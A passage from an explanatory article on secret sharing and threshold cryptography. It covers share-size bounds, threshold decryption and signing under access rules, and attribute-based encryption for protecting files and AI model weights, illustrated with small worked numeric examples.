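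42 + 17 + 58 + 83 + 9 = 209, which is 7 modulo 101

The dealer gives this value to both A and B. The dealer also splits it into two random parts, one for each of them, to use when they act together. With no officers, every set of executives is unauthorized. All eight pads then mask the secret. The masked secret is 12, and every executive gets a copy.

- A, C and D can recover the secret. A has the masked value, 7, and the two executives have all four pads between them. Subtracting the pads gives 7 − 167 = −160, which is 42 modulo 101.
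- A, B and C cannot. They lack the pad 58, which only D and E received.
- C, D and E cannot either. Their value of 12 includes the last pad, 22, which nobody received.

The same reasoning works for any rule. Suppose an authorized team needs to remove the pad for some set of executives. That set and the team's officers would together be unauthorized, so the set cannot include all of the team's executives. At least one of the team's executives is outside the set and so has the pad. If a team is unauthorized, the pad for its own set of executives hides every masked value it can obtain, and none of its members has that pad.

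Each officer stores two numbers and each executive stores five. With a one-bit secret, these would be 2 bits and 5 bits. The scheme designed for this rule needs only one bit per bit of the secret when the secret is a long key. (For a single-bit secret, Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski (2020), in *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet*, prove that even a 2-of-3 threshold needs shares of about 1.58 bits.)

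Nir's scheme uses 19 numbers in total, while splitting the key separately for every minimal authorized set uses 18. Nir's scheme is a poor choice for such a simple rule, but its shares stay within the same size limit however complicated the rule is.

AI models helped find the scheme. Nir asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a plan to reduce the size of linear shares, and after a few rounds of prompting it produced a scheme with an exponent of 0.73. Further conversations with that model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought the exponent down to 2/3 and then 1/2. Nir simplified the result, had GPT-5.6 Sol simplify it further, and checked all the proofs by hand.

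### Why linear schemes cannot do much better

By a counting argument, Nir's limit is essentially the best possible for linear schemes. A span program with N rows needs at most N columns, so its matrix needs at most N² entries. Over the field with two elements, there are at most 2^(N²) such matrices for a given assignment of rows to holders. There are roughly 2^(2^n) monotone rules, ignoring smaller factors in the upper exponent. To have enough matrices for all the rules, N² must be at least about 2^n, so N must be at least about 2^(n/2).

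This argument applies to almost all rules, but it left open whether a well-chosen field could make the shares much smaller. Nir's revised paper rules this out by proving that almost all rules need shares of about 2^(n/2) over every field at once.

Non-linear schemes can do slightly better in the worst case. Nir combined a linear method for the small and large sets with an existing non-linear one for sets near the middle, which gave an exponent of 0.496 in the first version of the paper and 0.494 in the revision. The improvement proves that the best schemes for the hardest rules are not linear.

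A counting argument does not identify a particular rule that needs large shares, but in 2018 Pitassi and Robere gave explicit rules that need exponentially large shares in any linear scheme. One possible way around their result was a *multilinear* scheme, which shares a list of numbers at once and so might need smaller shares per number. Khazaei (2026) closed off this possibility in *Rank Measures and Exponential Lower Bounds for Multilinear Secret Sharing* by showing that some explicit rules need exponentially large shares in every multilinear scheme over every finite field, even relative to the length of the list.

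### The gap for unrestricted schemes

Much less is known when the dealer may use any perfect scheme. Csirmaz proved in the 1990s that some rules need a share about n/log n times the size of the secret, and that some need shares totaling about n²/log n times its size. In 2008 he listed removing the logarithm as an open problem and suggested trying entropy inequalities beyond Shannon's standard ones.

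Williamson removed the logarithm in August 2026 using only the standard inequalities. For any number of holders n that is a multiple of 3 and at least 9, Williamson describes a rule whose shares must total at least (n²/9 + 2n/3) times the size of the secret. At least one share must be (n/6 + 1/2) times that size.

Suppose a company has 30 shareholders of its key: ten engineers, ten lawyers and ten directors. Each director has a list that pairs every engineer with a lawyer, and no pair appears on two lists. A team may use the key if it includes a director and at least one person from every pair on that director's list. The bounds require the shares to total at least 120 times the size of the secret, and at least one person's share to be at least 5.5 times that size.

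The proof adds up many applications of the two facts about information and overlap. Williamson built the main argument with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and checked it line by line.

This rule does not require very large shares. The formula for it contains 210 references to holders, so Benaloh and Leichter's method needs 210 numbers in all. The lower bound is within a factor of two of that. For n holders, the standard entropy inequalities cannot prove a lower bound above about n² on the total, so proving that a rule needs much more requires another method.

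Counting arguments do not give strong lower bounds on share size, because a non-linear scheme can be arbitrarily complicated even if its shares are short. Applebaum and Nir (2025), in *The Meta-Complexity of Secret Sharing*, say that no one knows how to prove stronger lower bounds, even assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Many researchers nevertheless believe that some rules need exponentially large shares, as Beimel conjectured in 1996.

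For the worst rule with 30 holders, the largest share must be at least 5.5 times the size of the secret, and Nir's scheme keeps it to at most 16,385 times. For a 256-bit key, those bounds are 176 bytes and 524 kilobytes. They were still the best known bounds in November 2026.

The gap is much smaller for five holders. *General versus linear secret sharing under statistical security* (Khazaei, 2026) considers 157 five-holder rules. For 140 of them, linear schemes are as good as any scheme can be. For 15 of the others, a non-linear scheme can do better if a negligible chance of failure or leakage is acceptable. In one case, the largest share falls from 5/3 times the size of the secret to less than 1.6502 times, which saves about half a byte with a 256-bit key.

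### What this means for an organization

A rule that people can write down briefly needs little share data. With the formula method, a policy that names holders 40 times needs at most 40 numbers in total, or 1,280 bytes for a 256-bit key. This assumes that any thresholds in the formula use a field large enough for the key, as they normally would.

Nir's scheme provides a limit for rules that have no short formula:

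| Holders | Most field elements in one share | Size for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 160 bytes |
| 10 | 17 | 544 bytes |
| 20 | 513 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 16,385 | 524 kilobytes |
| 40 | 524,289 | 17 megabytes |
| 60 | 536,870,913 | 17 gigabytes |

With 20 holders, even under the worst rule, each person needs no more storage than a short text document takes up. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki's method could require up to 92,378 numbers per person, or about 3 megabytes. The dealer's work is also manageable, with only 1,024 sets on each side and about a million combinations to check.

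A company is unlikely to need a rule that comes close to this limit. There are so many possible rules for 20 people that most take at least 23 kilobytes to describe, more than the size of a share. A board could not discuss such a rule, let alone check that it matches what the members intended.

In a group as large as 60 holders, the guaranteed limit on share size for irregular rules is no longer practical, so the organization needs a rule with some structure, such as departments, ranks or nested thresholds.

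No software can quickly find the smallest shares for every formula unless P = NP. Applebaum and Nir prove that it is coNP-hard to distinguish formulas that need only one-bit shares for a one-bit secret from formulas whose total share size must be almost as large as the formula itself.

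## Can the key be used under such a rule without being put back together?

In every example so far, a team has combined its shares to recover the key. The computer that does this then has the whole key, and whoever controls that computer can use the key again without asking anyone. *Threshold cryptography* avoids this. Each holder carries out part of a decryption or signature with their own share, and the team combines the results instead of the shares. In the university notes *Distributed Protocols*, Villar (2025) explains that holders can use a shared key this way many times without weakening it.

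Each use also needs a fresh agreement. A can help sign one document and refuse the next, which is impossible once somebody has the whole key. However, an authorized team can still pool its shares and recover the key if all its members want to.

### Decrypting with shares

ElGamal encryption uses powers of a public number. In a toy version, the public number is 8 and all results are taken modulo 607. The powers of 8 repeat every 101 steps, so exponents are computed modulo 101, as the shares were in earlier examples.

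Let the company's secret key again be 42. Its public key is 8^42, which is 201 modulo 607. To encrypt the message 100, a sender draws a random number, say 2, and sends two numbers:

- c = 8² = 64
- 100 × 201² = 515 (mod 607)

The sender multiplied the message by 201², or 339. Anyone with the secret key can find this mask, because c^42 is also 339. Dividing 515 by 339 then gives 100.

Under the officer-and-executives rule, the officers hold r = 60, and C, D and E hold 94, 4 and 15. Suppose A, C and D want to decrypt the message.

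- A calculates c^60 = 36.
- C calculates c^94 = 573, and D calculates c^4 = 343.
- C's and D's shares normally recover s − r with the multipliers 2 and −1. These multipliers now become exponents, and 573² / 343 = 60, which is c^83.
- The product is 36 × 60 = 2160, which is 339 modulo 607.

In symbols, the officer contributes c^r, the executives' results combine to c^(s−r), and the product is c^s, obtained without anyone calculating 42. To find A's share from A's contribution, an attacker would have to work out which power of 64 gives 36. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible at the sizes used in practice.

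Damgård and Thorbek (2006) explain in *Linear Integer Secret Sharing and Distributed Exponentiation* that the same approach works for any linear scheme, as long as the powers repeat after a publicly known prime number of steps. Since every monotone rule has a linear scheme, a company can decrypt under any such rule, including those with ranks or weights. Schemes that lack a simple weighted sum, such as the remainder-based scheme for weighted rules, need more complex protocols.

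This version of ElGamal protects only against attackers who watch without interfering. An attacker could double the second number, 515, and ask the holders to decrypt the result. The holders would get 200 and might not realize that they had revealed the original message. Villar notes that protection against active attacks is much harder and makes decryption less efficient.

Decryption also has a limit that signing does not. A company usually encrypts a large file with a symmetric key and uses ElGamal only to encrypt that key. After the team decrypts the symmetric key, it exists on a single computer, which could keep a copy.

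### Creating the key without a dealer

If a dealer splits the key, the dealer's computer has held all of it. To avoid this, each holder can act as a dealer. Each one draws a random number, splits it under the company's rule and sends out the shares. Everyone then adds up the shares they received. The key is the sum of the random numbers, and nobody ever calculates it.

A dishonest participant could hand out inconsistent shares, so the holders need a way to check them. Villar describes Feldman's method for threshold schemes, which also works for the company's matrix. Working modulo 607, the dealer of the toy key publishes 8^42 = 201, 8^60 = 601 and 8^11 = 193, where 11 is the slope of the executives' line. D's share is 4, which should equal 42 − 60 + 2 × 11. D therefore checks that 8^4 = 454 equals 201 × 193² / 601, and it does.

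The published numbers also make it possible to check a decryption. Anyone can calculate from them that D's share must turn 8 into 454. When D contributes 343, D can attach a zero-knowledge proof that the same share turns 64 into 343, which reveals nothing else about the share.

### Two kinds of signature that suit any linear scheme

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, work almost exactly like the decryption above. As *BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024) describes, the signer turns the message into a point on an elliptic curve and raises it to the power of the secret key. Each holder raises the same point to the power of their own share, and the holders then combine the results with the usual multipliers as exponents. They do not have to be online at the same time. The result is an ordinary BLS signature, so its size does not depend on the rule.

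Schnorr signatures need one more secret. With different letters, the equation in *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) is

z = k + e × s

Here s is the key, k is a random number used only once, and e is a public number that depends on the message. The random number must also stay secret, because anyone who knows it can solve the equation for the key.

The holders can create k jointly and share it under the same rule. Suppose k is 30, the officers hold 12, and the executives' line is 18 + 5x, so C holds 23 and D holds 28. If e is 7, each holder puts their two shares into the equation (mod 101):

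- A: 12 + 7 × 60 = 28
- C: 23 + 7 × 94 = 75
- D: 28 + 7 × 4 = 56

The usual multipliers give 28 + 2 × 75 − 56 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. This is the correct signature, since 30 + 7 × 42 also reduces to 21.

If the holders know in advance who will sign, each signer can multiply their share of the key by their multiplier for that team. A, C and D get 60, 87 and 97, which add up to 42. The rest of the protocol doesn't depend on the rule, because the team only has to add these *additive parts*. Each signer can draw their own random number, and k is the sum of those numbers.

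FROST, a widely used protocol for Schnorr signatures, takes this approach. Its specification, *FROST* (Connolly, 2024), covers only plain thresholds. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) studies the protocol's security against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while it is running, which had been an open problem. Anyone who uses FROST with another rule has to adapt the specification and check that the security proofs still apply.

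### When fractions cause trouble

An RSA signature is also a power, but the powers repeat after a number of steps that must stay secret, because anyone who knew it could calculate the private key. The holders therefore cannot divide exponents as they can modulo 101.

Under the company's rule, C and D use the multipliers 2 and −1, and D and E use 3 and −2. These whole-number multipliers cause no difficulty, but C and E need 3/2 and −1/2. Raising a number to the power of one half means finding a square root, which for RSA is as hard as breaking the key.

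Giving the executives the numbers 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would make every multiplier whole, but it would leak information about the key. The share of the executive numbered 4 would be s − r plus a multiple of 4, so an officer who knows r could help that executive find the key's remainder after division by 4.

Damgård and Thorbek's *linear integer secret sharing* prevents both problems. It requires whole-number multipliers for every authorized set. For every unauthorized set, it must also be possible to change the secret by 1, and the dealer's random numbers by whole numbers, without changing that set's shares. They prove that any formula made up of "and" and "or" gives such a scheme. For the company, this is the earlier version with seven numbers:

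| Holder | Numbers held |
|---|---|
| A and B | r |
| C | u and (s − r − v) |
| D | (s − r − u) and (s − r − v) |
| E | v |

Every authorized team now recovers the secret by addition alone. For example, C and E add s − r − v and v to get s − r, and an officer adds r to get s.

Secrecy is no longer perfect, because nobody can choose a random whole number from an infinite range with every number equally likely. The dealer uses random numbers about 128 bits longer than the key, which makes the leak negligible. For a 3,072-bit RSA key, each number takes about 400 bytes, compared with 384 for the key. C and D each store about 800 bytes.

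For plain thresholds, a protocol by Shoup multiplies the fractions by a whole number large enough to remove them, then uses the public RSA exponent to undo the effect. Damgård and Thorbek point out that this rules out small public exponents such as 3 without an additional security assumption. Their method works with any public exponent and any monotone rule.

Cramer and Fehr (2002), in *Optimal Black-Box Secret Sharing over Arbitrary Abelian Groups*, proved that if a threshold scheme's arithmetic has to work in every abelian group, how many numbers each holder keeps must grow with the logarithm of the number of holders. In their scheme, each of 100 holders keeps eight or nine numbers.

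Lattice-based encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, has a similar difficulty. Decryption gives an approximate answer, which the recipient rounds to find the message. Each holder also adds a small error to their contribution to hide their share. Modulo 101, the multipliers 3/2 and −1/2 are 52 and 50, so an error of 1 in C's contribution becomes 52, about half the range.

*Threshold Cryptosystems from Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boneh, Gennaro and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses schemes whose multipliers are all 0 or 1. The seven-number scheme has this property, so if A, C and E each add an error of at most 1, the total error is at most 3.

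Shared signatures don't require this kind of arithmetic. In *Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions*, Branco and Malavolta (2025) build them from any function that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and their method extends to monotone rules. The protocol has to work with the function's internal steps, not just its results, which tends to make such constructions slow.

### Why ECDSA is harder

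ECDSA, the signature method used by Bitcoin and Ethereum, combines the key with a secret random number in a different way:

z = (h + ρ × s) / k

The number h comes from the message, and ρ is a public number that depends on k. As in Schnorr signatures, both k and the key s must stay secret. But the holders must now multiply two shared secrets, 1/k and s, and linear schemes make only addition easy.

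In the classical method, each holder multiplies their share of one secret by their share of the other. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, each secret lies on a polynomial of degree 2, so the products lie on a polynomial of degree 4. Five points are needed to determine that polynomial, so all five holders would have to take part in a signature that the rule allows three of them to make.

For some rules, even having everyone present is not enough. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Cramer, Damgård and Maurer, 1997) proves that a suitable linear scheme exists if and only if no two unauthorized sets together include everyone, a condition called *Q2*.

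| Rule | Two unauthorized sets that include everyone | Satisfies Q2? |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | none | yes |
| Any four of five | {A,B,C} and {D,E} | no |
| Two officers, or any three people | none | yes |
| Three people, at least one an officer | {A,B} and {C,D,E} | no |
| One officer and two executives | {A,B} and {C,D,E} | no |

The company's own rule illustrates their proof. Suppose the dealer shares the number 1 by giving 1 to both officers and 0 to all three executives. When the holders multiply these shares by their shares of 42, the officers get 60 and the executives get 0. The product of the two secrets is 42, so some fixed weighted sum of the results would have to equal 42. The executives contribute nothing to that sum, so the officers could calculate the key from 60 alone, which the original scheme makes impossible.

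Any rule that requires people from two separate groups fails for the same reason. The first group is unauthorized, and so is the set of everyone outside it, because each lacks members of a required group. Together, these two sets include all the holders.

More generally, a rule fails Q2 whenever some group can block use of the key but cannot use it alone. Boards often want this kind of check, so the classical method is poorly suited to the rules they are most likely to choose.

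### Avoiding the condition

Modern ECDSA protocols avoid the need for Q2 by starting with additive parts, as FROST does. Once A, C and D have converted their shares, all three are needed to finish the signature. The rest of the protocol is then the same as for a key that always needs three people, whether the team qualified by number, rank or group. The rule therefore adds almost nothing to the time a team of three takes to sign.

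The signers still have to multiply two secrets together. If each secret is the sum of three parts, one held by each signer, the product has nine terms. Each signer can calculate one term alone, but each of the other six is the product of numbers held by two different signers.

Suppose A holds 5 and C holds 7. A encrypts the 5 with *Paillier encryption*, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and sends it to C. C multiplies the encrypted number by 7 without decrypting it, subtracts a random number, say 20, and sends the result back. A decrypts it and gets 15. A keeps 15 and C keeps 20, which add up to the product, 35. Neither has learned the other's number.

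An ECDSA signature takes two multiplications of this kind, one to multiply 1/k by the key and another to find ρ without revealing k. Three signers therefore need 12 two-person exchanges, and ten signers would need 180. The signers must also prove that they followed the protocol, which adds to the work.

CGGMP, named after its five authors, is a widely used protocol of this type. The library *multi-party-sig* offers a version with four rounds of communication and a seven-round version that can do most of the work before the message to be signed is known. According to the library's documentation, FROST is more efficient because Schnorr signatures are linear.

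Companies already use these protocols with plain thresholds. Varlakov and Katz report in *CGGMP21 In Rust At Last* that the wallet company Dfns protects its own signing keys with CGGMP. MetaMask's *mpc architecture* describes wallets that use DKLS19, another ECDSA protocol, which multiplies without Paillier encryption.

With additive parts, if D stops responding halfway through, A and C have to start again with E. Some versions of CGGMP can at least identify who caused the failure. Under a rule that satisfies Q2, the classical protocols can finish without the cheaters, because the remaining parties still form an authorized set. No protocol can guarantee that the others will finish if the rule gives the cheaters a veto.

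### Software for ranks and groups

The Taiwanese company AMIS used Tassa's scheme of values and derivatives to add ranks to ECDSA signatures. Its documentation, *Hierarchical Threshold Signature Scheme in ECDSA*, describes how holders create a key without a dealer, sign with it and refresh their shares. AMIS later added CGGMP and FROST to its library (Chuang, 2022, *Supporting EdDSA, Alice Hierarchical Threshold Signature Library*). Kudelski Security's *Audit of AMIS’ Hierarchical Threshold Signature Scheme* (2020) reported two medium-severity and eight low-severity security issues.

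AMIS (2022) argues that ranks are better than approval software because every valid signature must include the manager's share, so it is clear who is responsible after a theft. This is true if there is only one manager. With two, an ordinary signature shows that at least one of them took part but not which.

MaiCoin's *Introduction to Hierarchical Threshold Signature(revised version)* (2020) gives an example in which ranks are redundant. Two high-ranked shares are kept in offline wallets and one low-ranked share on a phone, and two of the three are required. Any two shares include one from an offline wallet, so a plain 2-of-3 threshold would authorize the same sets. Ranks matter only when the low-ranked shares alone could meet the threshold.

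AMIS's ranks can enforce the hierarchical reading of the company's rule, but the original rule needs groups, which a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase supports. Coinbase made the library public in March 2025, as Roberts (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Cure53, a security firm, had spent 25 working days examining the code in late 2024.

According to Coinbase, any set of parties that satisfies the access structure can sign with ECDSA. The organization writes its rule as a tree of "and", "or" and threshold conditions. An unofficial guide, *CB-MPC*, shows a demonstration tree that requires either an administrator or someone from human resources, plus two of three signers. This tree has the same structure as the officer-and-executives rule.

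In the code described in *So You Want MPC in Go* (Shainil P S, 2026), the program that creates the key takes the access structure as an input. Before signing, the program takes the names of the holders present and converts their shares into additive parts for that group. According to *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, recovery is still linear with nested thresholds, so the shares fit existing protocols for creating keys and signing.

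Each organization that uses the library has to decide whether a signature should be allowed. Coinbase also leaves it to the organization to confirm who is asking, check the transaction and protect the stored shares. Even when the shares guarantee that an officer took part, the officer may not have understood what the company was signing.

### One signature from many separate keys

*BLISK: Boolean circuit Logic Integrated into the Single Key* (2026), a discussion of a prototype for Bitcoin, takes another approach. Holders keep the keys they already have, and the software combines them into one public key for Schnorr signatures. It first rewrites the rule as an "and" of several "or" conditions. For the company, these are:

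(A or B) and (C or D) and (C or E) and (D or E)

Each condition corresponds to a group that can block the key, as in Ito, Saito and Nishizeki's method. The members of each group can each calculate a common secret key from their own private keys and public information. A team needs all four common keys to sign. The holders store no new secrets, but the software has to prove that each common key was formed correctly. Otherwise, A could substitute a key that B doesn't know.

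As with Shamir's padlocks, large thresholds need many conditions. The designers say that BLISK can handle an 11-of-15 threshold, which has 3,003.

Weighted rules can also work without splitting a key. *Threshold Signatures from Inner Product Argument* (Das, Camacho and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which signers use their own keys, and whoever collects the signatures adds a short proof that the signers' weights reach the quota. The scheme enforces the quota exactly, and a heavy signer does not have to store more shares than a light one. A complete signature has eight elliptic-curve elements, and the verification key has seven. On BLS12-381, a common curve, eight elements take between 384 and 768 bytes, compared with 48 or 96 for an ordinary BLS signature.

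The scheme needs public parameters from a one-time setup, and anyone who checks a signature must have software for this format. It suits blockchains with many signers of different weights. A company with five holders could instead attach three ordinary Schnorr signatures, totaling 192 bytes, and have the recipient check that they come from one officer and two executives. This also records which officer approved. Splitting one key is more useful when the recipient accepts only a single signature, or when the company needs the key for decryption.

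## Can the rule be attached to the encrypted file instead?

With a split key, several holders have to respond whenever someone wants to decrypt a file. That is reasonable for a master key but impractical for a company with thousands of datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), most of which any qualified employee should be able to open alone. *Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption*, or CP-ABE, suits such files. Whoever encrypts a file attaches a rule, such as "evaluator and cleared", and any user whose key contains attributes that satisfy the rule can open the file without a server checking the request.

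### From setup to decryption

Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, presented the first scheme of this kind in 2007. It has four steps:

1. An authority creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt files, and a master key, which it keeps secret.
2. The authority checks a user's attributes and uses the master key to make a personal key that contains them.
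3. Whoever encrypts a file writes a rule, and the software builds the rule into the encrypted file.
4. A user whose attributes satisfy the rule decrypts the file with the personal key.

As with ElGamal, the software uses CP-ABE only to encrypt the file's symmetric key. Anyone who has the file can read the rule, so the rule should not contain anything confidential.

The person who encrypts a file doesn't need to know who will qualify. Bethencourt and colleagues give the example of an FBI memo for public corruption agents in Knoxville or San Francisco, senior managers and one named consultant. An agent who joins the Knoxville office later can open the memo as soon as the authority issues them a key.

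The software enforces the rule with secret sharing. It picks a random number s for the file and splits it using a span program whose rows belong to attributes instead of people. The 2007 scheme accepted rules made of nested thresholds. Waters's 2011 paper, also titled *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, extended the method to any linear secret-sharing scheme and gave a stronger proof of security.

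Decryption relies on a *pairing*, a function that multiplies two numbers hidden in exponents without revealing either of them:

e(g^x, g^y) = e(g, g)^(xy)

Let α be the authority's master secret. The software multiplies the file's symmetric key by a mask, e(g, g)^(αs), so a user needs αs in the exponent to remove it. In simplified form, a user's key contains g^(α+t), where t is a random number that the authority draws for that user, and one part for each attribute. By pairing these with the encrypted file, the user gets two kinds of result, all of them in exponents:

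- The main part of the key gives (α + t)s.
- Each attribute in the rule that the user has gives t times that attribute's share of s.

If the attributes satisfy the rule, the usual multipliers combine the attribute results into ts. Subtracting this from (α + t)s leaves αs.

### Why two users cannot pool their attributes

Suppose the rule is "officer and executive", and C, an executive, has also become an officer. Let α = 42 and s = 30, with all exponents modulo 101. The software splits 30 into 12 for "officer" and 18 for "executive".

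| User | t | Main result, (42 + t) × 30 | Officer result, 12t | Executive result, 18t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, both | 5 | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| A, officer | 9 | 15 | 7 | none |
| D, executive | 14 | 64 | none | 50 |

C adds 60 and 90 to get 49 modulo 101. Subtracting this from 97 leaves 48, which is 42 × 30 modulo 101, so C can open the file.

A and D have both attributes between them, and their results add up to 57. But subtracting 57 from A's main result gives 59, and from D's gives 7. Neither is 48, because A's result is a multiple of 9 and D's is a multiple of 14.

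A and D could correct for this if they knew 9 and 14, but these numbers appear in their keys only as exponents. The authority must never reveal them, because if A learned 9, A could divide g^9 out of g^51, the main part of A's key, and get g^42, which opens every file.

Bethencourt and colleagues consider this protection essential to attribute-based encryption. Under their definition of security, an attacker who collects any number of keys must learn nothing about the file's contents, as long as no single key satisfies the file's rule.

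### One qualified person is not several who agree

In CP-ABE, "officer and executive" therefore means one person who is both. Thresholds in a rule also count attributes, not people. In one of Bethencourt and colleagues' examples, business staff can open a report if they meet two of three conditions: an executive level of at least 5, membership of the audit group, and membership of the strategy team. Kevin, a level-7 executive on the strategy team, meets two and can open the report alone.

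The officer-and-executives rule needs three people, so CP-ABE cannot express it. Suppose the board uses each person's name as an attribute and writes the rule as "(A or B) and any two of C, D and E". No single key satisfies this rule, so a secure scheme guarantees that A, C and D cannot open the file together, even though the board wanted to authorize such a team. The authority could give one person a key with all three names, but that person could then act alone.

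Other systems let people pool their credentials. Waters describes earlier designs in which each credential has its own public key. Whoever encrypts a file splits a secret under the rule and encrypts each share with the matching public key. The company could use this method to attach the officer-and-executives rule to a file, with one encrypted share for each of the five holders. The holders would need to keep only their own private keys. However, a team would still have to bring the decrypted shares together, and whoever encrypted the file would have to know the holders in advance.

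### CP-ABE at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses CP-ABE to control where its machines can use customers' private website keys. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which covers more than 400 data centers. A customer chooses a rule such as "country: US or region: EU". Every machine stores all the encrypted keys but can decrypt only those whose rules it satisfies. If a request needs a key that the machine can't decrypt, the machine forwards it to the nearest data center that can.

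The system also allows some exclusions, such as "country: not Japan". This exclusion works because the authority has already written a country into each machine's key, unlike a lawyer's objection to the use of a split key, which does not work. A machine with no country attribute does not qualify, because the rule requires a country other than Japan.

Ladd and colleagues compared their scheme with X25519, an ordinary public-key method, using rules and keys with 50 attributes:

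| Cost | CP-ABE | X25519 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting 23 bytes | 364 ms | 0.096 ms |
| Decrypting them | 30.1 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Extra data per encryption | 19,475 bytes | 48 bytes |
| User's secret key | 23,546 bytes | 32 bytes |

Fifty attributes is a deliberately extreme case, and Cloudflare reduces the overhead further by using CP-ABE only for a small number of intermediate keys, which machines decrypt and then keep in memory.

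At this size, encrypting a key separately for 400 recipients with X25519 would take about as much space as a single CP-ABE encryption. A company with 20 researchers could therefore use ordinary encryption and avoid the complexity of CP-ABE. CP-ABE is more useful when many people qualify, or when new staff must be able to open old files without anyone re-encrypting them.

### Locking parts of a model

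An AI company could attach a rule to each checkpoint, evaluation set or adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behavior). *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts different rules on different parts of one language model. All customers download the same encrypted model, but a hospital's key might unlock medical tasks and not programming.

The software measures how active each neuron is on sample data for each task and selects neurons that matter much more for one task than for the others. It encrypts each group of neurons with its own symmetric key and protects those keys with CP-ABE. Neurons that several tasks need go in separate groups, which a key for any of those tasks can decrypt. The customer's software removes any neurons it cannot decrypt.

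In a test on OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, locking the health task reduced the accuracy of next-token predictions on health text from 47% to 26%. Accuracy on the other four tasks fell by less than half a percentage point. The lock was weaker on programming in the larger Gemma-2-27B, which still predicted 51% of code tokens correctly with health and programming locked, down from 82%. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a locked model could no longer write meaningful code, but the encryption guarantees only that the locked neurons stay unreadable. The remaining neurons might still be able to do the task, or a customer might be able to retrain them to do it.

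CP-ABE adds very little time or data. It accounted for 0.12 of the 137 seconds needed to encrypt the 6.4-gigabyte OPT model, and it added 8.9 kilobytes to the download. To unlock another task, the developer creates a new 694-byte key in 6 milliseconds and does not have to send the model again.

CP-ABE prevents customers with keys for two different tasks from combining them to unlock a third. It doesn't prevent customers from sharing what they have decrypted, so a group whose members together have permission for every task can combine their parts and rebuild the full model. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor.

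*LATTEO* (2025) uses attributes to protect model weights during federated learning, in which participants train a model on their own data and share only the weights. A participant encrypts its weights and attaches a rule such as "Aggregation and Microsoft", so only a recipient with both attributes can read them.

Other recent designs rely on a trusted service instead. *CryptoTensors* (2025) encrypts the weights in a model file, but users get the decryption keys from a key broker that the design assumes is trustworthy. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), users submit a secret token with each request, and a small neural network uses it to choose an adapter. This routing can control what users of a hosted model see, but it doesn't protect the adapters from someone who copies the files.

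### The authority can open everything

The authority's master key can open every file. The authority can also create a key with any attributes, so an attacker who takes over the authority does not need to steal anyone else's key.

Ladd and colleagues reply that the authority needs no more trust than a server that enforces ordinary access rules. At Cloudflare, the same authority already issues the certificates that secure the company's critical internal services, so an attacker who controlled it could do more harm than reading the encrypted keys. This argument is reasonable for a company that already depends on such an authority, but less so for one that is splitting its keys to avoid trusting any single party.

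One alternative is to have several authorities. *Efficient Statically-Secure Large-Universe Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption* (Rouselakis and Waters, 2015) describes a scheme in which each authority issues keys for its own attributes and there is no central authority. For example, the security department could certify "cleared" and the research department "evaluator". Neither department could then open a file by itself if the rule were "cleared and evaluator", but either could if the rule were "cleared or evaluator". To prevent users from pooling their keys, the authorities derive the random part of each user's keys from that user's identity, so they must all identify people in the same way.

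The company can also put the master secret under the officer-and-executives rule. Let the master secret be 42 again, with the usual shares of 60 for A, 94 for C and 4 for D. To issue a key, each of them multiplies their share by the usual multiplier and adds a random number of their own (mod 101):

- A: 60 + 3 = 63
- C: 2 × 94 + 8 = 95
- D: −4 + 9 = 5

They send these values only as exponents, together with attribute parts made with the same random numbers. The new user multiplies the three contributions to get g^62 = g^(42+20), a normal user key with t = 20. Nobody has reconstructed the master secret, and no officer or executive can create a key alone.

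### Withdrawing access

Someone who loses an attribute still has the old key. The usual remedy is to put an expiry date in each key. In Bethencourt and colleagues' scheme, a rule can compare numbers, so a file encrypted on December 5 can require a key that expires on or after that date, and users don't need a separate key for every period.

But the rule compares two fixed dates and does not use today's date. A key that expires on December 31 will still open the December 5 file in January. It will fail only on files encrypted after December 31. Shorter periods limit the damage, but users have to return to the authority more often.

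Cloudflare can also replace its master key. To do so, the authority re-encrypts the intermediate keys and gives the machines new attribute keys. Ladd and colleagues note that an attacker who has already obtained an intermediate key can use it to decrypt new website keys until Cloudflare replaces the intermediate key too.

Replacing keys works better for websites than for model weights. A website can get a new private key, which makes a stolen one useless. Weights stay valuable, and a former employee who kept the encrypted checkpoint and the old key can open it years later.

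### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break the pairings behind most CP-ABE schemes. An attacker could copy an encrypted checkpoint now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. The main alternative uses lattices, and its security depends on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors.

Lattice schemes for CP-ABE are much less mature than pairing schemes. Gasparini, Onofri and colleagues published what they describe as the first direct benchmark of the two, *Cross-primitive comparison in CP-ABE*, only in March 2026. *Efficient Multi-Authority ABE from Learning With Errors Over Rings*, a 2024 conference paper, reports 28.6 seconds for encryption and 15.7 seconds for decryption. Cloudflare's pairing scheme took 0.36 and 0.03 seconds, although it was tested separately and has different features. Waiting 16 seconds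 for decryption would be unacceptable on a website but hardly matters for a checkpoint that researchers open once a day.

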